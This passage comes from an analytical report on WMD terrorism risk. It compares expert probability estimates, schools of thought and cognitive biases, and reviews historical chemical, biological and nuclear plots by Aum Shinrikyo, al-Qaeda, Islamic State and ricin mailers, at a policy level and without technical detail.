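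Allison's best point is that at least four of Mueller's twenty tasks assume the authorities know the uranium is missing and are chasing it or offering rewards. The unreported thefts described earlier suggest that they may not know. Allison's corrections are sound, but they are far too small to close the gap between Mueller's estimate and Bunn's. Even if all four tasks were certain to succeed, the odds would improve only from one in a million to 1 in 66,000. To reach Bunn's figure by removing tasks that each have a 50% chance of success, Allison would have to remove about sixteen of the twenty.

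Mueller's one-in-a-million figure assumes that a group follows one route and gets one try at each of twenty tasks. This assumption is a more serious problem for the figure than any objection Allison raises. A real group can look for another seller if the first is a fraud, and al-Qaeda and Aum both survived failures in their search for weapons. Three tries at a task with a 50% chance of success give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. If all twenty tasks allowed three tries, the whole plot would have a 6.9% chance of success, slightly above Bunn's estimate.

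Some failures don't allow a second try. A group can recover from a bad purchase but probably not from a police raid, and a bomb that fails to go off may be the only one it has. If ten tasks allow three tries and ten allow only one, the chance of success drops to about 1 in 3,900. Mueller adds that failures expose terrorists and show defenders which weaknesses to fix. He similarly argues that easier routes have their own obstacles. Getting a finished bomb from a state or stealing one would shorten the list of tasks, but a government would have to hand over a weapon it could not control, or the thieves would have to get past guards and locks.

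The number of attempts supports the warnings only if each attempt has a substantial chance of success. Mueller finds that even a thousand attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would give slightly less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of at least one success. He thinks a dozen or so attempts is the most one could realistically imagine. On Bunn's figures, a dozen attempts would give about a 50% chance.

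Mueller's own view seems less extreme than either calculation. He writes that the chances need not be one in 3.5 billion, but are not "anything like" one in a thousand. If he means the chance per attempt, six attempts at just under one in a thousand would still give nearly 0.6% per decade. At Bunn's cost of $4 trillion for an attack, the expected loss would be up to $24 billion a decade, whereas one in a million gives $23 million. The larger loss could justify much more security at nuclear sites, and the smaller almost none. Mueller favours securing bomb material, keeping a reliable inventory of it and improving the science of tracing it, which fits the larger figure much better.

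### Why terrorists choose guns and bombs

Sprinzak (1998), in *The Great Superterrorism Scare*, identified two assumptions behind the official alarm. The first was that anyone with a college science education could make a devastating weapon in a basement. He called this "largely valid", but only for the few who could overcome the problems of production, handling and dispersal, a qualification that nearly withdraws his agreement. The second was that the world was full of fanatics eager to use such a weapon, which he called "utterly false".

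He argued that most terrorists have political aims, want public sympathy and hope to live to enjoy the result. He also argued that they become violent gradually and in groups, so police can identify the dangerous ones early. He allowed three exceptions: apocalyptic cults such as Aum, peoples seeking revenge for a genocide or facing destruction, and small deranged cells, which would probably lack the skill. He did not include Hamas and Hezbollah because he thought their leaders understood that a Hiroshima-like disaster would end their movements.

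Sprinzak's article never mentions al-Qaeda, although it appeared in the autumn of 1998, just after the group had killed more than 200 people at two American embassies in East Africa. Allison cited the September 11 attacks of 2001, along with Jenkins's change of mind, to rebut the claim that terrorists hold back from mass killing. That rebuttal succeeds, but Sprinzak's point about early warning holds up better, since Osama bin Laden had publicly declared war on the United States in 1996.

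Another version of the argument still holds after September 11. Cameron observed in *WMD Terrorism in the United States* (2000) that terrorists who want to kill many people have generally used conventional weapons such as explosives. The Oklahoma City bombers killed 168 people that way. The September 11 hijackers also avoided unconventional weapons, and Mueller stresses that they needed only nineteen men, rudimentary flight training for four of them, and an airline policy of cooperating with hijackers. Jenkins revised his view of how many people terrorists wanted to kill, but a group that wants to kill thousands can still prefer the method most likely to work.

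This is a preference for reliability, so it depends on the argument that unconventional weapons are hard to make. If one became easy to make, or if governments closed off the alternatives, the same preference could lead terrorists to choose it. The preference also explains much of the same record as Mowatt-Larssen's claim that al-Qaeda was waiting until it had the right weapon. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence of how hard the group was trying to get one.

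Mueller thinks al-Qaeda did not try very hard to get weapons of mass destruction. One of its ideologues complained in his diary that bin Laden would not even pay for planning a project on them. Evidence that the group tried to buy uranium in Sudan around 1993 apparently comes from one man, Jamal al-Fadl, who left after it caught him stealing $110,000. The supposed buyer and a Sudanese intelligence agent both say the purchase never happened. If al-Fadl's story is false, there is one fewer known attempt, and because so few are known, an attempt rate based on them would fall noticeably.

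But Mueller's evidence has weak points too. It includes denials of a uranium deal from two men who had reason to deny it, and Mueller himself reports that Pakistani scientists who met bin Laden in 2001 found him "intensely interested" in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Al-Qaeda went further with biological weapons and paid a microbiologist to look for equipment and a virulent anthrax strain. Leitenberg judges the work incompetent, which is a reason to doubt al-Qaeda's ability but not its interest.

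### Vulnerability mistaken for threat

A city can be vulnerable to an attack that nobody is able to carry out. Cameron complained that official assessments measured how vulnerable American society was instead of whether terrorists had the desire or ability to exploit it. Eight years later, an assistant secretary of homeland security offered to illustrate the "current biological threat environment" to Congress by describing the effect of an attack on a city like Providence, Rhode Island. The description identified no one who could carry out such an attack, and Leitenberg called it a classic vulnerability assessment.

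The government's exercises also made assumptions that favored the attackers. In Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, each patient infected ten others, compared with a historical average of three. A plague exercise the year before had also used ten, compared with a historical average of one. Leitenberg argues that these rates gave the players almost no chance of containing the outbreak. In some of the plague exercises, the terrorists simply "obtained a sample", which skipped the hard work of finding a source and turning the pathogen into a weapon.

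The organisers can reasonably reply that an exercise can test hospitals without explaining how an attack would happen or estimating its likelihood. That defence fails when somebody uses the exercise as evidence that an attack is likely, and Leitenberg says Dark Winter helped persuade Vice President Dick Cheney to make bioterrorism a priority. Even as a drill, the exercise could mislead planners about which measures work if its simulated disease spread three times too fast.

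From 2006 the Department of Homeland Security used a computer model to rank 28 biological agents by risk. The model multiplied the likelihood of each agent's use by the projected consequences, and ran more than a million combinations of variables. But much of the information on likelihood came from the subjective judgements of dozens of weapons experts. Leitenberg suspected that the intelligence agencies had little to add, because few if any terrorist groups were running germ programmes. Running the model many times shows what the experts' guesses imply, but not whether they are right.

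A National Academy of Sciences committee also criticised the model, but wanted it to include an intelligent adversary who adapts to defences. Leitenberg thought this would make the model even less realistic, since no terrorist group had yet mastered elementary microbiology. But an adversary can adapt without being skilled. An incompetent group that gives up on germs and goes back to truck bombs has adapted too, and modelling that choice would probably lower the estimated risk of a germ attack.

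In late 2008, a congressional commission forecast in *World at Risk* that terrorists would more likely than not attack with a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively. At a panel described in Security Management's *Nuclear Threat*, Benjamin Friedman of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that the report offered no analysis to justify this claim. Leitenberg points out that the commission had itself accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological capabilities were "rudimentary". Both the forecast and the estimates could be right if the groups were about to improve quickly or if a very small attack would count, but the commission needed to argue for one or the other.

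The usual reply to the skeptics is that intelligence agencies miss things. Allison recalls that Aum had a chemical weapons factory and a billion dollars, yet American officials later testified that the cult was "simply not on anybody's radar screen". This is a good answer to anyone who infers that there are no such groups because none are known. Sprinzak would say that nobody was looking, since a Japanese magazine had run a seven-part series on the cult in 1989. Either way, the possibility of hidden groups is a reason to be unsure about the risk, but it does not let anyone estimate the likelihood of an attack from a study of vulnerability.

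Leitenberg's own method deserves the same scrutiny. He compares the five Americans killed by bioterrorism with the 36,000 killed by influenza in an average year. Past deaths are a good guide to ordinary influenza but a poor one to any danger that lies mostly in a single rare event. Leitenberg knows this, since in 2005 he also argued that bioterrorism was a lesser danger than a new influenza pandemic, which had killed almost nobody yet. He quoted a World Health Organization official who said that the world was "now in the gravest possible danger of a pandemic". That warning sounds much like the ones he was attacking, but the official could point to a base rate, since there had been three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century.

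### The rewards for predicting the worst

An official usually suffers little for warning of an attack that never comes, but he may lose his career if he gives reassurance just before one happens. If he expects a false reassurance to hurt him 99 times as much as a false alarm, he does best to warn whenever he puts the chance of an attack above 1%.

Money can also encourage people to exaggerate the threat. Sprinzak described a company that was selling a poison gas detector and believed it was about to enter a "multi-billion dollar world market". A former chairman of the joint chiefs of staff sat on the board of an investment firm that had bought the only maker of an anthrax vaccine. Between the anthrax letters and 2008, the US government authorised $57 billion for biodefence. Leitenberg quotes the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman calling the threat a "cash cow".

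Leitenberg went further and said that people who warned of attacks had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) quoted the charge approvingly. The inflated infection rates and the casualty figures are good evidence that the exaggeration was systematic. Showing that it was deliberate would require evidence that people knew their claims were false, not just that they profited. A motive to exaggerate would not make Danzig's and Allison's arguments wrong, and anyone can check those arguments.

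The incentive argument weakens appeals to authority. Allison opens his reply to Mueller by saying that experts and officials are "virtually unanimous" about the danger, then cites a designer of the hydrogen bomb, a former defense secretary and the investor Warren Buffett. If people in such positions would issue much the same warning at a 2% risk as at a 50% risk, their agreement is weak evidence of how large the risk is. But the incentive argument doesn't show that the risk is low. Allison also replies that warnings can fail to come true because people heed them, a claim that needs evidence about what prevention achieved.

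Leitenberg also thinks the warnings did harm. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Leitenberg concludes that the overheated American discussion provoked the group's germ programme. The message is striking evidence that the discussion contributed, but it cannot show that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored such weapons. Aum had started a germ programme by 1990, years before the American warnings peaked.

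## The middle view that small attacks are likely and catastrophic ones rare

Many who wrote about WMD terrorism expected terrorists to keep using poisons and germs, usually crudely and with few deaths, and thought mass killing unlikely but possible. In *Predicting Peril or the Peril of Prediction?* (2011), Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological weapons, called this group pragmatists. He placed them between the pessimists, who warned of an attack, and the optimists, who were skeptical of those warnings.

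Koblentz counts Allison, Danzig and Carter as pessimists, and Mueller, Leitenberg, Sprinzak and Jenkins as optimists. His pragmatists include Bruce Hoffman; Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons; and Jessica Stern, who had worked on Russia at the US National Security Council. He treats the schools as ideal types, since the same person might argue from different schools at different times. But the only notable people he names as having changed schools are Hoffman, a former optimist, and Stern, a former pessimist.

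Other writers divide the debate differently. Stover (2011), in *CBRN Terrorism Obsession Prior to 9/11*, describes only two camps, "doomsayers" and "naysayers". Some skeptics see Gary Ackerman, cited below as a leading example of the middle view, as an alarmist. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) lists him with Allison and Senator Lugar among those who publicised the fears of "supposedly 'informed' persons".

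### Three readings of the Tokyo attack

All three schools relied on the same few cases, above all Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, which killed 12 people. Pessimists saw that a private group had made a nerve agent and used it on civilians, while optimists saw that a rich cult with trained scientists had tried to kill thousands and failed.

Pragmatists accepted both points. Koblentz counts among them an advisory panel that Congress set up to judge how well the United States could respond to a WMD attack at home. In its *First Annual Report to The President and The Congress* (1999), the panel said that terrorists might be losing their old restraint about such weapons, but that Aum's failure arguably refuted the growing talk of how easy the weapons were to make and use. It concluded that small attacks were more likely than catastrophic ones in the near term, and that terrorists would probably go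 on preferring ordinary explosives.

This affected both spending and planning. The US health department's bioterrorism budget was $7 million in 1996, and the department requested $230 million for 2000. The advisory panel feared that cities that prepared only for thousands of casualties might mishandle the first minutes and hours of an attack that hurt dozens.

Stern had made a similar forecast in *Weapons of Mass Impact* in 1996. She argued that chemical and biological weapons frighten people out of proportion to the number they kill, so a terrorist can get a lot of attention from a small attack. She had analysed 195 incidents of deliberate or threatened contamination, by criminals as well as terrorists. Only 20 had killed anyone, 86 people in all, and 41% were threats that nobody carried out. She expected terrorists to poison food or release a chemical in an enclosed space, which might kill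 hundreds. She thought "macro-terrorism", with hundreds of thousands of deaths, would remain unlikely.

Stern was replying to Tucker's *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, and the two pragmatists disagreed about motive. Tucker thought these weapons might attract groups that cared more about killing many people than about publicity. If Stern is right, a small attack can give terrorists what they want, so they have little reason to improve their methods. If Tucker is right, many small attacks are failed attempts at large ones, and the attackers may try again with better methods. Ackerman and Jacome later reported that many cases in the Maryland database were probably attempts at mass killing, which gives Tucker's view some support.

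### Shortcuts that push estimates down or up

Koblentz wanted to know why people with the same evidence reached such different conclusions. He argued that when evidence is thin, people rely on mental shortcuts (heuristics) that cause systematic errors (biases). Much of the research he used comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

One well-known bias is *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky (2008), whose survey of biases Koblentz often cites, illustrates it by asking whether a random English word is more likely to begin with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people say it is more likely to begin with R because such words are easier to recall, but R is more common as the third letter.

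The availability heuristic can make people underestimate a danger they have never pictured. Koblentz could cite only two studies of mailed anthrax from before the 2001 letters, one by the defence contractor SAIC and one by the Canadian military. Long before, in a foreword to a book about Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling had described this error as confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable.

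Hindsight bias can also make people too confident. Once something has happened, the signs that pointed to it stand out, so people think they could have seen it coming and expect to spot the next one in advance. Sprinzak's faith in early warning is open to this objection. The magazine series on Aum looks like an obvious warning now, but in 1989 it was one exposé among many. Pragmatists make the same mistake. Bale and Ackerman wrote in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats* (2004) that the authorities could "undoubtedly" have prevented the Tokyo attack if they had acted on press investigations of the cult.

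But availability can also make a danger seem greater than it is. After September 11, President Bush received a daily "threat matrix", a list of possible attacks that included many unconfirmed reports. Anyone who reads such a list every morning will find it easy to imagine an attack, even if few of the entries are real.

A vivid story can have the same effect through the *conjunction fallacy*. Each added detail makes a story less likely to be true, because more things have to happen, but often makes it more convincing. President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 novel about an engineered virus released in New York, and was worried enough to ask officials how plausible it was. A detailed government exercise can mislead its players in the same way.

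Another shortcut, *representativeness*, is to judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a familiar case. A wealthy apocalyptic sect resembles Aum, so an analyst may rate it as dangerous, although hardly any such sects have tried to make nerve gas. Bale and Ackerman complained that much of the writing on terrorists' abilities relied on a few prominent cases, mostly Aum.

Dread can make people ignore probability altogether, an example of what psychologists call the *affect heuristic*. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Cheney wanted the government to respond as if Pakistani scientists were certainly helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, even if the chance was only 1%. This is a rule for acting, not an estimate of risk, but an official who follows it has little reason to find out whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%.

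### Why neither camp escapes

Some of these errors bias the two camps in opposite directions. Kahneman and Tversky found that people overestimate the chance that every step in a long chain will succeed, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen. Someone who warns of a nuclear plot may overlook how much can go wrong. Mueller avoids that mistake by listing twenty tasks the plotters must complete, but he may underestimate the chance that some attempt succeeds, because his list leaves out second tries and other routes.

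Koblentz also discusses biases that make the debate worse without clearly favouring either side. Experts tend to be too sure of their estimates and to read new evidence as support for what they already believe. For example, Mowatt-Larssen took the years without a major al-Qaeda attack after 2001 as a sign of patience, while Mueller took them as a sign of weak interest, and both became more confident in their views.

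The argument therefore applies to both sides. Before skeptics attribute the warnings to vivid imagination, they need to ask whether they find a catastrophe implausible only because they have never seen one. Those who issued the warnings also need to ask how their own scenarios have affected their judgement before they accuse skeptics of a failure of imagination.

None of this shows that the truth lies in the middle. Psychologists can measure bias in the laboratory because they ask questions with known answers, such as how many words have R as their third letter. Nobody knows the true chance of a catastrophic WMD attack, so we can't tell which biases are larger or whether they cancel out. If one expert says 30% a decade and another says 0.001%, both may have reasoned badly, but one may be nearly right. Koblentz also drew on Tetlock's finding that "foxes", who combine many ideas, forecast better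 than "hedgehogs", who fit everything into one. This seems to favour pragmatists, though Tetlock's evidence comes mostly from more ordinary political questions.

It is also unclear how much the biases affected what governments did. Hoffman told Congress after September 11 that much American planning for mass-casualty attacks had assumed that attackers would use germs or chemicals. Stover set out to show that an obsession with such weapons had contributed to the failure to foresee the hijackings, but found that while the rhetoric may have come close to obsession, research topics, policies and intelligence priorities did not. Scholars may also have been less divided than the three schools suggest. Ackerman's *Defining knowledge gaps within CBRN terrorism research* contrasts alarmist media scenarios with a mostly sober academic literature.

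### Ackerman on what technology could change

Ackerman gave the fullest version of the middle view. Experts usually described WMD terrorism as a "low probability, high consequence" threat, but Bale and Ackerman thought the attacks to expect were better described as "high probability, low consequence" and would mostly involve toxic chemicals or radioactive material. They agreed with Cameron that official assessments paid too little attention to what terrorists wanted.

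In 2018 Ackerman and Jacome judged that a true WMD was out of terrorists' reach in all but a few scenarios. Attackers might release industrial chemicals or highly radioactive material already stored near a city or, with great luck, get a working nuclear or biological weapon from a state's arsenal. In both cases someone else would already have done the hardest technical work. Ackerman and Jacome thought existing security measures could prevent these attacks if governments kept them up.

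They were more worried about new technology. Making enough nerve agent for a mass-casualty attack used to require large equipment and experienced chemical engineers, and leaks or explosions were a constant risk. Chemical microreactors, which combine ingredients in tiny channels on a chip, could let someone make small quantities in a basement with far less danger and less chance of detection. Several running for long enough could produce a large amount. Biotechnology kits were removing the guesswork from some laboratory procedures, and online courses were spreading basic technical knowledge. Few terrorists do advanced scientific research, so the threat depended most on how soon an invention became a product that anyone could order.

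The Provisional IRA's mortars and the submarines that the Colombian guerrilla group FARC built in the jungle show that armed groups can master difficult engineering when they have money, time, expertise and a safe place to work. But a group can test a mortar and learn from each failure, which is much harder with a nuclear bomb or a contagious germ.

The risk from a new technology also depends on whether terrorists adopt it, so a tool can add a lot to what they could do in theory while adding little to the risk. Ackerman's Terrorist Technology Adoption Model assesses whether a group will learn of a technology, decide to pursue it and manage to acquire it. If only a handful of groups are likely to pass all three stages, governments should watch those groups, but if many could do so easily, governments should consider controlling the technology itself.

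The model also implies that one successful attack would encourage others by proving that it can be done. Ackerman and Jacome point to how quickly jihadist groups copied one another's use of armed drones. The Tokyo attack offers less support. Some experts had expected it to inspire imitators, but nine years later Bale and Ackerman found no significant rise in WMD terrorism. Ackerman could reply that the attack killed too few people to encourage others, but then only a much deadlier attack could test his claim.

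It is also unclear whether the danger was already growing. Ackerman and Jacome say the threat "is not decreasing", and report that the share of high-concern cases rose from 47% before 2011 to 70% afterwards. But by their figures, the database recorded about two-thirds fewer cases a year from 2012 to 2016 than from 1990 to 2011, so the number of high-concern cases a year probably fell.

### Could the middle view be wrong?

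Only the pragmatists, who held the middle view, predicted all three of these things: small attacks would continue, a catastrophe would remain unlikely in the near term, and the danger would grow as technology spread. A catastrophe within a decade would have favoured the pessimists, but the absence of one does not separate pragmatists from optimists, because both expected it. The smaller attacks are better evidence for telling those two apart. The optimists were closer to the truth if terrorists largely gave up on chemical and biological weapons after Aum's failure, and the pragmatists were if terrorists kept using them crudely. If those attacks also became deadlier as better tools came on sale, that would support Ackerman's fear about technology.

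Critics can object that no outcome would prove the middle view wrong. A small attack fits the claim that small attacks are likely, a quiet decade fits the claim that large ones are rare, and even a catastrophe would be consistent with the view, which doesn't rule one out. The objection applies especially to Bale and Ackerman, who called crude attacks on the United States "inevitable" and said that at least one or two large ones were "bound to occur eventually", but gave no date for either. They also wrote that nobody could predict WMD attacks with scientific certainty. These claims are compatible, since a seismologist can also be sure that an earthquake will come without knowing when, though seismologists can usually estimate how often earthquakes occur.

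The economist Mohtadi applied extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large events, to about 26,000 terrorist incidents between 1968 and 2006. He put a credible worst case at 5,000 to 10,000 deaths, and found that the expected wait for an event of that size was getting shorter every year. He considered conventional weapons the main threat, but thought the pattern of past incidents meant a very large CBRN attack couldn't be dismissed. Evidence can eventually count against his claim that the wait is shrinking, and no single terrorist attack has yet killed 5,000 people.

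Stating rates would make the rest of the middle view testable too, though the claim about small attacks could be tested much sooner than the one about catastrophes. Suppose a pragmatist expects an average of one fatal small attack a year and a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic one. If her first figure is right, the chance of a decade without a fatal attack is about 1 in 22,000, so such a decade would all but refute it. But the chance of 25 years without a catastrophe is 78% if her second figure is right, and 98% if the annual chance is 0.1%, as a skeptic might estimate. Those 25 years would therefore only slightly favour the skeptic's estimate, even though it is ten times lower.

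## What terrorists tried between 1990 and 2026

Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes the latest edition of the University of Maryland database that Ackerman and Jacome used. It lists 593 events from 1990 to 2024 involving non-state actors with a known or possible ideological motive. In 284 of them, someone carried out or attempted an attack. The agent killed people in at least 65 of these attacks. In total, 546 people are known to have died and at least 5,845 were injured.

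Deaths over the thirty-five years therefore total little more than half the 1,000 that this report uses as the threshold for one catastrophic attack. For 28 attacks, public information does not show how many people the agent killed. If all 28 were fatal, the share of attacks that killed anyone would rise from 23% to 33%. (Binder gives 31.3% for the known cases, which does not match his own counts.) But a thousand deaths would be hard to overlook, so these gaps do not affect the number of catastrophic attacks, which is zero.

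Sixty-five fatal attacks in 35 years is nearly two a year, about double the rate assumed for the imaginary pragmatist above. Binder finds a general decline in events since about 2000, interrupted by surges. The last year with more than ten events of any kind was 2017, and every attack on the list since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. Some recent plots may still be missing, because details often emerge years later, but the decline looks more like what the optimists expected.

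The main surges in attacks came from Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. The number of attacks in a year depends heavily on whether a group like these is active, so a long-run average is a poor guide to any particular year.

An "attack" in these figures can also be minor. About 84% of the attacks involved chemicals, and only 28 involved biological agents. Since 2011, the only biological agents used have been toxins. The last attempted radiological attack was in 2009. The nuclear cases, 3% of all events, were attempts to acquire material. The list includes 22 attacks by opponents of abortion and 22 events in 1998 that the Chinese government blamed on a single group.

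At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place amid an insurgency. Binder complains that researchers have confused insurgents with terrorists for decades. He is right when it comes to judging the warnings, because Allison and Danzig were worried about a strike on a major city. An insurgent who fires chlorine at soldiers has shown that he can get chlorine, but not that he could carry out such a strike.

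The cases that mattered most in the debate varied widely in resources and very little in deaths.

| Programme or plot | Resources | Deaths from the agent | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, germs, 1990–95 | Its own laboratories and a large budget | None | No virulent strain, unqualified staff |
| Aum Shinrikyo, sarin, 1992–95 | The same budget and a team of scientists | About 20 | Diluted agent, inefficient release |
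| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | One government scientist, according to the FBI | 5 | He sent only small amounts |
| Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, about 1999–2001 | A medical technician and a hired microbiologist | None | No virulent strain, then the US invasion |
| Chlorine bombs, Iraq, 2006–07 | Commercial chlorine and truck bombs | Few or none | The explosions dissipated the gas |
| Islamic State, chlorine and mustard, 2014–17 | A captured city, taxes, some 30,000 fighters | Few | Poor agent, low output, unsuitable munitions |
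| Ricin letters and plots, 2003–26 | Usually one or two people | None reported in the cases below | Arrest, interception or a change of plan |

### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo had nearly everything that people warning of WMD terrorism feared a group might acquire. It had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and recruits from Japan's best science departments. Its leader hoped to start a war between Japan and the United States. But the Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* reports that the cult could not buy a significant capability on the black market, and its own scientists had to spend years developing one.

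The cult's germ programme produced nothing that could kill. Leitenberg thinks the main reason was that its only anthrax strains were vaccine strains, though production was also faulty and the staff were not competent. The man in charge had trained in virology and veterinary medicine, not bacteriology. Leitenberg first published this explanation in 1999, using information from the chief toxicologist of the Tokyo region, and two Japanese books later corroborated it.

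He also refutes the claim, repeated in "innumerable reports", some of them in professional journals, that Aum made botulinum toxin. The cult never had a culture of the bacterium that produces it. Analysts who relied on those reports credited Aum, the main example of what a private group could achieve, with two biological weapons when it had none.

The chemists did better, making sarin in 1992–93. In June 1994 the cult released some in Matsumoto, killing eight people. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 12 or 13, depending on the count, and injured more than a thousand. Crowded underground trains should have favored the attackers, but they had made this batch in a hurry, and the Counter Extremism Project attributes the low death toll to the diluted agent and its inefficient release.

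Aum spent tens of millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons, or roughly a million dollars or more per death. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, more than twice the toll of both sarin attacks. Skeptics can fairly cite that comparison, but Aum made a real nerve agent, and nobody knows how many people a purer batch would have killed. Its sarin programme is therefore much weaker evidence than its germ programme that terrorists lack the capability.

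### The anthrax letters

Within weeks of September 11, 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters carried slogans such as "Death to America", and they seemed to the White House to show that foreign terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, the army scientist, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. Even if the FBI had the wrong man, the quality of the powder suggests that whoever made it had specialist training.

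Leitenberg notes that few officials or analysts mention the anthrax letters when they discuss terrorists. The letters are the one case in which the small death toll is weak evidence of the attacker's ability, because he may not have wanted to kill many people. He had a dangerous product but posted only small quantities of it, and some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin. Aum's and al-Qaeda's failures are evidence that the work is hard, but the five deaths from the letters are not.

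### Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan

Al-Qaeda started later and got less far. It chose a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree from an American college to run its biological work. He had tested blood and urine as a medical technician in the Malaysian army, and Leitenberg judges that he was unqualified and achieved nothing. The group also paid a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate to look for supplies in Europe, but he failed to get a dangerous strain. After the Taliban fell in December 2001, investigators found a steriliser in the group's facilities, but no public record shows that they found equipment for growing germs in quantity.

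Al-Qaeda's nuclear effort went little further than talk. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a scientist who had lost his post in Pakistan's nuclear programme, met Osama bin Laden and sketched a bomb for him. Bin Laden told him that he already had the material for one, which was almost certainly false. The group had probably bought radioactive waste. In November 2001 bin Laden nevertheless told a Pakistani journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". His statements were evidence that he wanted such weapons, but anyone who relied on them to judge what he had would have been badly wrong.

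Al-Qaeda's chemical work consisted of gassing caged dogs and rabbits. Leitenberg says images and descriptions of these experiments appeared in hundreds of journal articles, contractors' studies and news stories, though he does not think the experiments count as chemical warfare. The chemical threat was also exaggerated, on a smaller scale, in Jordan, where intelligence officers stopped a truck bomb plot by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's network. The plot became known as a chemical attack, but according to a list Leitenberg obtained, the trucks carried a very large amount of chemicals for explosives and a very small amount of pesticide.

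Al-Qaeda's programmes in Afghanistan killed nobody. An invasion ended them, whereas Aum's germ programme failed on its own after five years. What al-Qaeda could have achieved with more time is part of the question of prevention, but the group had not solved the problem that defeated Aum, obtaining a dangerous strain.

### Chlorine and mustard in Iraq and Syria

Supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq had warned that Saddam Hussein might arm terrorists. After he fell, some of his former security officials tried to obtain chemical weapons. From late 2003, their network recruited two Iraqi chemists, one after the other, to make a nerve agent and mustard gas. Leitenberg calls both men incompetent. The two produced only a very small quantity of ricin, which the younger one made on his own initiative. By June 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the team searching for Saddam's weapons, had broken up the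 network.

The survey group's report nonetheless described the "maturity" of the network's chemical production and the severity of the threat. Leitenberg says this is false, because the network had only managed to put chemicals into a very small number of mortar rounds. An official body thus overstated a plot even after it had arrested the plotters and examined their work.

Other Sunni insurgents found chemical shells left over from Iraq's programme of the 1980s and put them in roadside bombs. Because a state had made the shells, the insurgents skipped the production work that stopped everyone else, but the chemicals still had little effect. The shells were old and not designed for roadside bombs, so the result shows only that a group can possess a state's weapon without being able to use it effectively.

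From late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to its truck bombs. The gas was easy to find because Iraqis used it to treat water. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, later recalled that the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not. American forces killed or captured many of the bombers, and the attacks stopped. Leitenberg dates the start of the campaign to October 2004 and attributes it to the former security officials' network, which by his own account no longer existed by then. He agrees that the bombs failed as chemical weapons.

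Al-Qaeda in Iraq later became Islamic State, which had greater resources than any group before it. It took Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in 2014. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City. Its first chemical weapons were chlorine and other industrial chemicals, and in 2015 it started firing sulphur mustard from mortars and rockets.

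In 2015 Julie Bishop, the Australian foreign minister, spoke of "highly technically trained professionals" working for the group, some of them from the West. Leitenberg thinks such reports were muddled or spurious, and that a single French national apparently made the mustard gas. Control of a large city probably helped more, since he could work there undisturbed and the group could pay for what he needed. He still made little, and firing it must have destroyed much of it, because the mortars and rockets were not meant for chemicals. Leitenberg found very few reported casualties and no reported deaths, though Iraqi officials said a 2016 chemical attack on the town of Taza killed at least one child.

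How often Islamic State used chemicals is uncertain. A private firm, IHS Markit, counted 76 incidents up to October 2017, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria. Only 17 reportedly involved mustard, and international inspectors verified just a handful of those. Leitenberg warns that the total may be much too high, because it relied on claims by Islamic State, which wanted to look dangerous, and by the Syrian government, which was blaming insurgents for its own chlorine attacks. Binder's figures support Leitenberg's suspicion, since the Maryland list has only 51 attacks in the two countries by all groups over 35 years.

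Mosul also held two powerful radioactive sources of the kind hospitals use to treat cancer, and Western intelligence agencies feared they would end up in a dirty bomb. The Counter Extremism Project reports that Islamic State never touched them. According to Leitenberg, the group did not know where they were, so the episode is no evidence that it would have declined to use them. It does show that the presence of material in a city is a poor predictor of an attack, even when terrorists govern the city.

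*Chemical Terrorism*, a 2024 report by the US National Academies, finds that terrorist groups have done more harm with chemicals than with biological or radiological weapons. The Iraqi and Syrian cases fit that finding, but the harm was modest. Islamic State killed thousands of people in these years, nearly all of them with guns, knives and explosives.

### Ricin, the amateur's poison

Many cases involve ricin, usually held by one or two people with little training. It comes from castor beans, which are widely available. It is lethal in small doses but poorly suited to killing crowds. The best-known ricin murder, that of the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov in London in 1978, had a single target and was almost certainly the work of an Eastern Bloc intelligence service.

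Many of the American cases involved personal or political grievances. In 2003, according to a chronology by the local broadcaster KION, someone mailed ricin with a demand that the government drop new rules on truckers' sleep and work schedules. In February 2008, a man in Las Vegas went to hospital with breathing problems, and ricin was found in his hotel room eight days later. The Department of Justice's *Foreign National Pleads Guilty to Mailing Ricin to President* describes a dual citizen of Canada and France who mailed a letter containing homemade ricin to President Trump in September 2020 and eight similar letters to law enforcement officials in Texas.

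The Maryland list of ideological attacks leaves out most letters of this kind. Binder notes that four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012 were plainly criminal rather than ideological. A forecaster who predicted biological attacks on American leaders could therefore claim five successes or one, depending on whether criminal attacks count.

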